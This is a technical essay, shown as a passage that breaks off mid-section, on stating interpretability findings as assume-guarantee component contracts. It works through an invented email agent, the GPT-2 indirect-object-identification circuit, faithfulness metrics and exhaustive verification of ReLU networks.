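# What an interpretability finding must state to serve as a component contract

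## Assume-guarantee contracts and interpretability findings

Contract-based design is a method for engineering large systems in which every part is specified by an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption is what the part requires of its surroundings, and the guarantee is what the part delivers when that requirement is met. The method is meant for industries such as cars, aircraft and consumer electronics, where separate suppliers build the parts and one company has to fit them together. Much of the trouble arises at that last stage. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a 2008 industry survey in which 63.0% of integration, test and verification tasks ran late in the automotive sector and 66.7% in the medical sector.

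Interpretability is research into what happens inside neural networks, such as those behind today's language models. Training sets a network's internal numbers, so there is no design document, and researchers try to work out afterward which parts do what. Their findings mostly concern one mechanism on one set of prompts. People who argue that an AI system is safe tend to want much broader claims, such as that a model holds no deceptive goal. If a finding could be stated as an assumption and a guarantee, engineers could combine it with what they know about the rest of a system, as they already do with facts about brakes and sensors. Whether it can be stated that way depends on exactly what a contract is.

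The idea started in software. Floyd-Hoare logic, from the late 1960s, attached conditions before and after each piece of a program, and Bertrand Meyer later popularised the approach as "Design by Contract". Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) extended it to components with both functional and non-functional aspects, as part of the European research project SPEEDS. Several rival theories appeared around the same time, and the 2018 monograph *Contracts for System Design* brings them under one abstract scheme. According to Leonard's review of the monograph, a contract in that scheme is a pair of sets, the correct implementations and the legal environments.

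### Behaviours and the pair (A, G)

The basic object is the behaviour, which *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) describes as a formalised execution, one instance of a component operating. For a voltage amplifier at rest, a behaviour is a pair of numbers, the input voltage and the output voltage. If timing matters, a behaviour has to be a whole history of voltages. The modeller includes only as much detail as the question needs.

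Let B be the set of all behaviours anyone could write down, whether or not a real device could produce them. A component M is then a subset of B, namely the behaviours it can display. A property P is also a subset of B, namely the behaviours with some quality of interest, such as safety. M satisfies P when M ⊆ P, that is, when everything M can do has the quality. Connecting two components means intersecting their sets, because a joint run has to be possible for both of them. (Some requirements compare several runs with one another, as certain security properties do, and these need the larger theory of "hypercontracts" that Incer Romeo also develops.)

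A contract is a pair (A, G) of properties. An environment E is legal for it when E ⊆ A. A component M implements it when

A ∩ M ⊆ G

so that every run M can display inside the assumption also lies inside the guarantee. Runs outside the assumption do not count either way.

Suppose a company has an email agent with two parts. The first is a language model that reads an email thread, drafts a reply, and flags the draft if it contains a customer record. The second is a gate, a short conventional program that either sends the draft or holds it back. One behaviour of the agent is its handling of one email from start to finish, including the thread, the draft, whether the draft was flagged, and what, if anything, was sent.

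In the model's contract, the assumption is that the thread is in English and at most 8,000 tokens long, and the guarantee is that every draft containing a customer record carries a flag. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 8,000 tokens is very roughly 6,000 English words.) In the gate's contract, the assumption is that the flags are correct, and the guarantee is that no customer record leaves the company.

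"Correct" here means that no draft with a customer record reaches the gate without a flag. A stricter meaning would also require that no other drafts be flagged. The model's guarantee would not satisfy that stricter assumption, since nothing in the model's contract rules out false alarms. The weaker meaning is enough here because false alarms delay some of the company's email but leak nothing.

### Saturation

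When a French thread arrives, the model's contract requires nothing of the model. It may flag the draft, fail to flag it, or produce gibberish. Saturation writes that freedom into the guarantee, by replacing G with

G ∪ ¬A

where ¬A means everything in B outside A. The new guarantee is wider: a run now lies in it if the run meets the original guarantee or if the assumption has failed. The contract's legal environments stay the same, because A has not changed. Its implementations stay the same too, because A ∩ M ⊆ G holds exactly when M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, proved in Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs, that the same states satisfy a contract before and after saturation. That is some comfort given that Leonard found misprints in the monograph's mathematics and had to rework parts of it by hand.

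Saturation is useful because the same contract can be written in several ways. Incer Romeo gives the example of an amplifier contract with the assumption that the input i stays below 2 in magnitude and the guarantee that the output o equals i. One could also write the guarantee as "o equals i, and i is below 2 in magnitude" or as "o equals i, or i is at least 2 in magnitude". The same devices implement all three versions, but the three guarantees are different sets, so comparing guarantees without saturating them first can give the wrong answer. Saturating the contract always gives the widest version, which here is the third. Incer Romeo reasonably prefers the original version for communicating with people, but the formulas below take saturated contracts as inputs.

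### Refinement

Refinement is the relation that allows one contract to stand in for another. A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when

A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

which is to say that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The two inclusions point in opposite directions. A replacement part has to work everywhere the old one worked, and its runs have to stay within what the old guarantee allowed.

Suppose the company buys a new model whose contract makes the same guarantee about flags but covers English threads of up to 16,000 tokens. That contract refines the old one. So does a contract that keeps the 8,000-token limit and adds a guarantee to flag bank details. But a contract that guarantees flags for both records and bank details only in threads of up to 4,000 tokens does not refine the old one, because the old contract covers a 6,000-token thread and this one doesn't.

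If a new contract for one part refines the old one, the resulting system contract also refines the old system contract. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, call a version of this property independent implementability. The company can therefore swap in a model whose contract refines the old model's without redoing its analysis of the gate.

### Composition

Composition takes the contracts of two parts and produces the contract of the assembly. For saturated contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) the formula is

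G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined guarantee is the intersection of the two guarantees, because every run lies in both if both parts keep their contracts. The combined assumption looks odd. It includes A₁ ∩ A₂, the runs in which the outside world satisfies both parts' assumptions, but also every run outside the combined guarantee. At first sight, these extra runs are the ones in which something has gone wrong.

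The explanation is that each part belongs to the other's surroundings and may do some of the work. In the 2015 slides the composed assumption is the largest set A that meets two conditions:

A ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ and A ∩ G₁ ⊆ A₂

The outside world, together with what part 2 guarantees, has to be enough for part 1's assumption, and vice versa. The left-hand condition allows A to contain anything in A₁ or outside G₂, and the right-hand condition allows anything in A₂ or outside G₁. Because the contracts are saturated, everything outside G₁ lies in A₁, and everything outside G₂ lies in A₂. Intersecting the two sets that the conditions allow therefore gives the formula above. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, use the same formula for any finite number of parts and describe the result as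 the strongest contract that a system satisfies when its components each meet their own.

Incer Romeo illustrates this with two amplifiers in series. The first assumes that its input i is below 2 in magnitude and guarantees that its output o equals i. The second assumes that o is below 1 in magnitude and guarantees that its output o′ equals o. A designer wants the contract "if i is below 1 in magnitude, then o′ equals i", which doesn't mention the internal wire o. The raw formula gives a more complicated contract, but the designer can derive the simpler one from it because the guarantee o = i turns the second amplifier's condition on o into a condition on i.

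The email agent works the same way. Each of its runs is one of eight kinds, depending on whether the thread is within limits (English and at most 8,000 tokens), whether the draft contains a record without a flag, and whether a record leaves the company.

| Thread within limits | Unflagged record in draft | Record leaves | Model keeps its contract | Gate keeps its contract | Run lies in composed A |
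| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The composed assumption includes every run whose thread is in English and at most 8,000 tokens long. Whoever supplies the agent's threads therefore only has to meet those two limits and doesn't need to know about flags. Among these runs, both parts keep their contracts in only one kind, and in that kind no customer record leaves. The composed contract therefore refines the simple one the company wanted, which guarantees that no customer record leaves if the thread meets the two limits.

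Without the added term, A would exclude the two kinds of run in which the thread is within limits and a record is unflagged. The system's assumption would then include correct flags, and the company's mail server would have to ensure them, which is the model's job. The added term also admits the run in which the thread is out of limits, the flags are correct and a record gets out anyway. This is harmless because the gate has broken its contract in that run, so the run cannot occur when both components meet their contracts.

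In this agent, the dependence runs one way, from the model to the gate. Kanno and colleagues point out that when two parts rely on assumptions about each other, each is permitted to violate its guarantee if the other has violated what was assumed about it.

### Who has to make the assumption true

The bottom row of the table is the worrying case. A French thread comes in, the draft contains an unflagged record, and the record goes out to a stranger, even though both parts have kept their contracts. An investigator who looked only at the guarantees would find no fault.

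Failures of this type are common in ordinary engineering. According to the 2018 monograph, incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use are a recurrent cause of failures that send work back and forth between companies and their suppliers. It cites missing information about failure modes, interference through shared resources, and boundary conditions. It adds that designers at one level tend to rely on hidden assumptions about other levels, and nobody can check an unwritten assumption against the real properties of those levels.

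A strong assumption also makes a guarantee easier to meet. Incer Romeo notes that, in the limiting case where the assumption already contains everything in the guarantee, any component implements the contract. A vendor could assume that no draft contains a customer record and then offer the company's guarantee with a model that cannot recognize one. The contract would be valid but useless, and one can see that only by reading the assumption.

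Theories differ on whether the environment must satisfy A. *OCRA*, a paper by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta on a tool that checks refinement automatically, describes the disagreement. Most work on assume-guarantee reasoning treats the pair as a plain implication, in which the guarantee holds if the assumption does. Contract-based design calls such an assumption "weak". The environment doesn't have to satisfy it, and when it fails, the implication remains true but gives the engineer no information. In contract-based design proper, the contract binds the environment as well as the component, so a component is incompatible with any architecture where the environment does not satisfy the assumption.

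On the implication reading, the model's contract does not cover the French thread. On the stricter reading, the model may not be installed in a mail system that lets French threads through, so the design is wrong before any record leaks. The model still has no power over the mail system, since "components cannot constrain their environment" (2015 slides). Whoever assembles the system must discharge the assumption by showing that something else makes it true. Here, the company could put a filter in front of the model to reject long threads and threads in other languages. If the filter works on every input, the assembled agent needs no assumption about incoming mail.

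The stricter reading seems better for safety arguments, because an implication with an unchecked premise is little help to a company that wants to know whether its records will leak.

### The vocabulary of interpretability

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers that do arithmetic on lists of numbers, one list per token. An activation is one of these intermediate numbers at a particular point in the network for a particular input, though the word can also mean the whole list. Activations change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed after training.

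A feature is a pattern of activation that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "this text is in French". The pattern is often a direction. If each list of activations has 4,000 numbers, researchers can treat it as an arrow in a 4,000-dimensional space and measure how far it extends along that direction. They call the feature active when the measurement passes a threshold they choose.

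A circuit is a subset of the network's parts that, according to the people who found it, carries out a particular behaviour. It might consist of units in an early layer that detect account numbers and units in a later layer that use the result.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If a probe on layer 20 can distinguish drafts that contain customer records from drafts that don't, layer 20 contains that information in a readable form, but the network may not use it. Researchers can test whether it does by patching, which means running the network again with chosen activations replaced, for example by values from a different input, and checking whether the output changes.

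### Two levels of composition

In a contract argument, a neural network can be either a component combined with other software to make an agent system, or a system whose components are circuits. These two levels are easy to confuse.

Contract theory allows components to be nested. Cimatti and colleagues show a component split into two parts, one of which is split into two again, with contracts at every level. For each split, the engineer must show that if the parts meet their contracts, the whole meets its own. The engineer must also show that each part's environment, which consists of the whole's environment and all the sibling parts, meets that part's assumption. The email agent would be at the top of such a tree, with the model and the gate beneath it and a couple of circuits beneath the model.

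The interface between the model and the gate consists of a draft and a flag. Engineers chose it, can inspect both sides, and can write a filter if an assumption proves awkward. The interface between circuits consists of activations, and researchers draw the boundaries after training. A circuit's surroundings are the thread plus the rest of the network, including every other part that adds to the activations the circuit takes in. To discharge an assumption about those surroundings, researchers must know something about parts of the network they may not have studied. Even a perfect contract for one circuit yields a contract for the model only when combined with contracts for whatever else affects the output.

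Success with the whole model does not carry over to its circuits, or the reverse. The gate could use a sound contract for the whole model even if no one had found a circuit in it, but it could not use a well-understood circuit until someone had worked out what that circuit implies about the flag.

### A direction in layer 20

To continue the invented example, suppose an interpretability team studies the company's model and reports that a direction in layer 20 was active on 200 test drafts with customer records. The company proposes to replace the model's contract in its safety argument with this finding. Under contract theory, this is valid only if the finding, written as a contract, refines the contract it replaces.

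To write the finding as a contract, the behaviours must include the layer-20 measurement, because a run has so far consisted only of a thread, a draft, a flag and what was sent. The most literal version then has the assumption "this run is one of the 200 tests" and the guarantee "the direction is active".

Refinement requires the new assumption to cover everything the old one did, which was every English thread of up to 8,000 tokens. The literal contract's assumption covers only the 200 threads the team tested. On any other thread the assumption fails, and the saturated guarantee permits anything, including an unflagged customer record. Incer Romeo notes that engineers can also say that a component has a property with some probability. A sample might support such a claim if the team had drawn it suitably, but the model's contract is not probabilistic.

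Suppose the team extended the result to every English thread within the limit, so that the direction was active whenever a draft contained a customer record. The finding's assumptions would then match the model's, but its guarantee would still differ. A run in which the draft contains a record, the direction is active, and the flag is missing satisfies the finding's guarantee but violates the model's. The gate receives the draft and the flag but not layer 20's activations, so a model that represented customer records accurately but never flagged them would leak every one.

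The company needs a link to the output, and the natural way to supply it is with two smaller contracts inside the model, both keeping the old assumption about the thread. Under the detection contract, if the draft contains a customer record, the direction in layer 20 is active. Under the flagging contract, if the direction is active, the draft carries a flag. Together they give the model's guarantee, so the gate can work as before. The 200 drafts are evidence for detection in those 200 cases, but not for flagging, because the reported result does not mention the flag.

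The team also tested no drafts without customer records, so the direction may be active on every draft the model writes. That would refute the claim that it represents customer records, but it would not weaken the guarantee. If flagging held as well, the model would flag every draft, the gate would hold them all back, and the company's agent would be safe but would never send an email.

The flagging contract requires that the flag appear whenever the direction is active. To test this by patching, the team would have to insert the direction into drafts that lack it and check whether a flag appears, for threads of every kind the assumption allows. If the team instead removes the direction and the flag disappears, that shows only that the flag depended on the direction in those drafts.

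## What a circuit finding states and what it leaves out

The layer-20 finding was invented. A real finding better shows which parts of a contract researchers tend to supply, so this section examines a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny and long obsolete, but Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this circuit the most studied in any language model.

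Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found the circuit while studying how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John is the subject, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

### The task and the circuit

The team wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names, plus places and objects from a short hand-made list. Each template had two versions that differed in which name appeared first. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The team measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

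GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and it "attends" to the tokens it draws on most. The MLP processes the activations at each token separately. According to Wang and colleagues, 26 of the 144 heads carry out most of the IOI task. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information to the end of the prompt, mostly as the position of the first "John" and less as the name itself. Name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition heads' signal turns their attention away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

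The circuit's remaining heads fall into four classes. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by another route. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and the team could only guess why. Backup name movers do little until someone disables the regular name movers.

To find these heads, the team worked backward from the output with a technique it called path patching. Each prompt had a counterpart with three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice and neither answer was right. The team ran the model on both prompts, then reran the original with one head's output replaced by its output on the counterpart. It held all the other heads at their original values, so the change could reach a chosen destination only by the direct route. If the logit difference then fell sharply, that route had carried information the task needs. Three heads stood out when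 the destination was the output, and the team called them name movers. Four S-inhibition heads stood out when the destination was the name movers, and the team continued in this way back toward the prompt.

The team then tested the whole circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the counterpart prompts, computed separately for each template. They did the same to the circuit's own heads at tokens where those heads were supposed to play no part. Averaging keeps what is constant across the prompts, such as the template's grammar, and removes what varies, such as the position of each name. The average logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, and the 87% that remained is the circuit's faithfulness score.

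Wang and colleagues reported several weaknesses in the circuit. When they disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backups compensated. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the two still behaved alike if the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09, most of the original logit difference. The circuit also doesn't explain the MLPs, which were left running throughout, although disabling all of them after the first layer makes the model fail the task.

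### Seven fields

A component M implements a contract (A, G) when A ∩ M ⊆ G. Checking such a claim requires knowing what M, A and G are, and using it also requires knowing how to connect it to other components, how to tell when it stops applying, and how far to believe it. For a circuit, recording all of this takes seven fields.

| Field | Why the definition requires it | Entry from Wang and colleagues |
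| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact weights | M is one particular set of behaviours, and other weights give another set | GPT-2 small |
| Inputs, and whether the claim covers all or most of them | The sign ⊆ allows no exceptions, so a claim with exceptions needs a distribution over which to count them | Prompts from 15 templates, on average |
| Values given to the parts outside the circuit | The rest of the network belongs to the circuit's surroundings, and so to A | Averages over the counterpart prompts |
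| Error measure and tolerance | G is a set only if each run is definitely in it or out of it | Logit difference, which should stay "similar" |
| Link to the output | Other components can use only what reaches the interface | Logits of two names |
| Conditions that end its validity | The inclusion holds for one M and one A, and lapses if either changes | A test with both names repeated |
| Strength of the evidence | The inclusion concerns every run in A, and researchers have usually seen only some | Samples, plus a search that found failures |

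Taken literally, the circuit's contract assumes that the prompt comes from the templates and that everything outside the circuit is set to its average value. It guarantees that the logit difference averages about 87% of the full model's.

The second half of that assumption is a serious problem because nobody sets the other heads to their averages when GPT-2 small runs normally. The assumption is therefore false on practically every prompt a user could send, and a saturated contract permits any behavior when its assumption is false. To apply the experiment's 87% figure to the model as it normally runs, one would have to add that the heads outside the circuit do nothing on these prompts that changes the answer. The greedy search gives some reason to doubt that.

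The guarantee has a different defect, which is that it states an average over many runs. In contract theory, one should be able to decide whether a single run lies in G. Here the average can still hold even if the circuit picks "John" on one prompt. The team could have made a claim about each prompt, since its templates and word lists generate at most about 119 million prompts, few enough to run through a model this small. But that claim would have needed exceptions, because even the full model prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of cases.

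The link to the output is clearer, because the logits are the output. But the measure compares only two names. The right name received an average probability of 49%, so sampling the model's next word will often give neither Mary nor John. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI, compared with the 99.3% above. The two studies may have used different prompts or counted success differently, and a tolerance based on either number would be hard to use without its scoring rule.

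Loose wording can also attach a claim to the wrong interface. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong name's logit. In Wang and colleagues' account, these heads mainly change where the name movers attend, and the name movers write to the logits. The two accounts predict different results from disabling the name movers.

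The most encouraging entry is the limits of validity. If the mechanism works by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The circuit therefore suggested a condition for the assumption, that only one of the names occurs twice. Good results on the templates would not have suggested it. The team concedes that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort. Fine-tuning would also invalidate the contract, since it changes M.

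### Changing what the rest of the network does

How much the 87% owes to the choice of averages is something Miller and colleagues measured directly. They identify six decisions behind any such score:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace a part's output everywhere or only along particular connections
- what value to replace it with
- at which tokens to do so
- whether to destroy the right signal or restore it
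- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six decisions.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections between heads, but tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced connections at the tokens the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's does. Using values from a single counterpart prompt instead of an average gave lower scores, and so did replacing values at every token. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

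A circuit's score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before taking a percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Averaging first gives a score of 98%, but taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, which is the more damaging result for a contract about individual runs.

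The different scores need not contradict one another, because the replacement values are part of the assumption. Each set of values gives a different contract, and one circuit can do well on one contract and badly on another. Miller and colleagues give an example in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what share of the letters so far are x's. One connection matters only for the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Overwriting its activations with zeros removes the positions and breaks the program, so the connection has to be in the circuit. The connection can be left out if researchers instead overwrite its activations with those from another input, because the positions survive. Both answers are correct, and an engineer combining two circuit findings has to check that their assumptions about the rest of the network are compatible.

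### Translating activations into concepts

Guarantees about internals usually mention a concept, as in "these heads signal that John is a duplicate". To check whether a run satisfies that guarantee, someone must first specify which activations count as the signal. Researchers using a method called causal abstraction do this explicitly by proposing an algorithm and mapping its variables to the network's activations. They then change a variable in the algorithm and make the matching change in the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two then give the same output.

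Most researchers allow only linear maps, in which a variable corresponds to a direction or a set of directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. In experiments, they aligned the IOI algorithm with language models that had random weights and reached 100% accuracy. They also aligned it with the smallest models in the Pythia family, a series of open research models, although those models cannot do the task. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map does carry some information about the network.

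This is a worse problem for a contract than a low score would be. If an untrained network satisfies a guarantee, the guarantee doesn't constrain the network, because the map is what makes it hold. Any model could likewise implement the vendor's contract in the email example, because the assumption already contained the guarantee. The contract therefore has to specify the permitted kind of map as part of the error measure. Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A map also covers only the concepts researchers have listed, and the list may be incomplete.

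### When interpretations compose

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest attempt to say when an interpretation composes. It borrows from abstract interpretation, which analyses programs by replacing exact values with simpler descriptions. It treats the network as a chain of parts and the interpretation as a readable program with the same number of steps. At each junction, one function translates activations into the program's concepts, and another translates those concepts back into activations. Four axioms then compare the network with the program, and each allows them to disagree with probability at most ε on inputs from a stated distribution.

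In the main case study, the team trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₃", and up to five variables. The model was right 99.76% of the time. According to the team's interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check the clauses against different true/false assignments to the variables, and the final step outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. For each part, the table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for ε.

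| Axiom | What has to agree | Parser | Neurons | Final step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The network's state after this part, translated into concepts, and the program's state when run from the start | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| 2. Component equivalence | The same two states, but with the program's step starting from the network's own translated state just before this part | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
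| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's output with and without the program standing in for everything up to this part | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4. Component replaceability | The network's output with and without the program standing in for this part alone | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The team did not test two further axioms, which set a goal for future work. Both involve compiling the program back into a network. Axiom 5 requires the compiled network to be identical to the original, including its parameters, while Axiom 6 requires only the same architecture and number of parameters.

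Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because errors accumulate along the chain. If each part's interpretation is wrong with probability at most ε, the interpretation of the first i parts together is wrong with probability at most iε. At 1% per part, that bound reaches 100% after 100 parts and guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the guaranteed chance of the whole chain being right would fall to about 37%. Palumbo and colleagues could derive a bound for replaceability only by assuming, among other things, that every part of the network is invertible.

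The bound can also be far too pessimistic. For the formula model, the errors of the three parts add up to 18.6%, but the measured error at the end of the chain is 1.3%, because the final step needs only one active neuron and many mistakes therefore don't change its result. The team also replaced 1% of the clauses in the parser's interpretation with random ones. The error at the end of the chain rose to 3.2%, but the component scores for the later parts did not change, so checking those parts one at a time would have missed the damage.

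The case study seems to contain a mismatched interface. The interpretation counts a neuron as active above 0.5. But when the team replaced the neurons with the program, it had to set the active ones to 2, because setting them to 0.5 changed the model's output on about 25% of formulas. In contract terms, the neurons' part guarantees an activation above 0.5, but the final step assumes a stronger condition.

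One description of a circuit can be less accurate than another about the internals but more accurate about the output. The team's simpler interpretation of the 34 neurons was wrong about their state on 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the more complex one. But replacing the neurons with the simpler interpretation changed the output on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3%. A safety argument that depends only on the final answer should therefore use the simpler interpretation, which is another reason to state the link to the output separately.

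A finding must state its tolerance just as carefully, because the measured error depends on which differences count. The parser's error rises from 0.004% to 84.9% if the order of the two terms in a clause counts. Ignoring order is sensible because it makes no logical difference, but the finding has to record that choice. A similar problem arises in the second case study, a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Palumbo and colleagues confirmed earlier researchers' interpretation of it with an ε of 0.03% by treating the middle part's states as equal whenever they had the same effect on what followed. When they compared the states rounded to one decimal place, ε was 100%.

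These axioms fill most of the seven fields because they require a particular network, a distribution of inputs, explicit maps and a numerical tolerance. The team also reports ε with a confidence bound. The axioms cover most inputs but never all, whereas some researchers have attempted proofs for circuits that cover entire continuous regions of inputs. They also stop applying when users send inputs from a different distribution.

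Palumbo and colleagues sketch how to apply the axioms to the IOI circuit by giving the program dummy steps, which do nothing relevant to the task, for the heads that Wang and colleagues did not interpret. That would make the missing claim about the rest of the network testable. Redundancy remains an obstacle. If two parts of the network carry the same information, the program can be wrong about either one without changing the output, because the other part makes up for it. Catching such an error requires replacing several parts at once, in every combination, and Palumbo and colleagues say their axiom for this cannot be checked efficiently in its present form.

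### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also means that a network may have more than one circuit for the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, all consistent with its activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

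When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

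The result is discouraging for someone who wants to know how the network really computes its answer, but it is much less of a problem for a contract, because one component can satisfy many contracts at once. If 85 circuits each compute "exclusive or" on the tested inputs, then the 85 corresponding statements are all true, and an engineer who needs only the right output can use whichever is easiest to check. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic position, in which an explanation must be useful for prediction or control but need not be unique.

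Problems arise when a contract depends on a mechanism being the only one that produces a behavior. Disabling the name mover heads in GPT-2 small barely affected its answers because other heads could do the same job. If a company disabled one circuit that copies customer records into emails and then guaranteed that no records would appear, it could be wrong for the same reason.

The 85 circuits agree on the inputs that the team tested but may disagree on others, so predictions about new inputs may also be wrong. A safety argument may rest on the claim that the network will handle unfamiliar inputs correctly because it works by one particular circuit. That claim requires a reason to prefer that circuit to the other 84. Running the network on the unfamiliar inputs could provide a reason, but it would also show whether the network handles those inputs correctly, without any need for a circuit.

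## The case for claims that hold on every input in a bounded domain

Running a network on one input shows only what it does on that input. Some interpretability researchers therefore want to prove claims about every input in a specified set, the domain D. They define D precisely enough for a program to decide whether any given input belongs to it. For example, they might claim that a certain subcircuit cannot activate a forbidden feature on any input in D, or that a guard layer lets nothing through on any input in D unless a particular internal condition holds.

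The case for such claims comes from debugging. People built language models and can change them, so studying how one works only for scientific understanding misses an opportunity. Someone who repairs a program traces the fault to one part, changes that part, and checks that nothing else broke. To do the same with a network, an engineer has to know whether the bad behaviour can ever occur in the bounded domain D while the suspected mechanism is inactive. A complete answer is either an input on which this happens or a proof that no such input exists. Testing can find such an input, but it can prove that none exists only if it covers all of D.

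The same researchers reject global safety proofs, such as a proof that a model will never produce harmful output. They argue that even with an exact definition of "harmful", no verification method that exists or that they can foresee could cover every input to a large language model. They expect a research programme that promises such a proof to produce an empty theorem or false confidence. They compare the problem to verifying a web browser. Nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that certain routines never misuse memory and that the sandbox blocks certain kinds of escape.

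An exhaustive check also detects redundancy. If a second route bypasses a disabled circuit on any input in D, the check will find that input.

Exhaustive claims are also the only kind that fit contract theory's definition of a contract as written, and they compose without loss. The errors that can accumulate along a chain in Palumbo and colleagues' axioms disappear if every part's error is zero.

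### On/off patterns that imply an output

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) gives an early technical version of the idea for networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU is a neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, in which case the neuron is "on", or zero otherwise, in which case it is "off". Once an engineer knows which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is linear arithmetic.

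Their running example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The two neurons in the first layer produce

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

and the two in the second layer produce

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b) and d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The score for class 1 is c − d, and the score for class 2 is d − c. Suppose a is on and b is off, so b is zero. Then c is 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and d is zero, so class 1 wins. This pattern occurs exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so the network chooses class 1 at all of the infinitely many points in that wedge. Gopinath and colleagues describe a precondition on the inputs, together with the output property it implies, as a formal contract for the network.

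A pattern can also concern a single layer deep in the network. It then usually covers many more inputs, because different patterns in the earlier layers can lead to it. Once proved, such a pattern links an internal condition to the output, a link the layer-20 finding lacked.

To find candidates, the team ran a network on a large dataset, recorded which neurons were on, and trained a decision tree to predict the output from those records. They kept the branches that had no exceptions in the data. Then they passed each candidate to Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks, which tries to prove the claim and can return a counterexample if it is false.

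The team tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network they chose has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and gives one of five steering instructions, including "clear of conflict". A typical safety property has the form A ⇒ B, where A is a range of positions and speeds and B is the right instruction. If σ is a pattern at some layer in between, one can prove the property in two steps:

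A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B, therefore A ⇒ B

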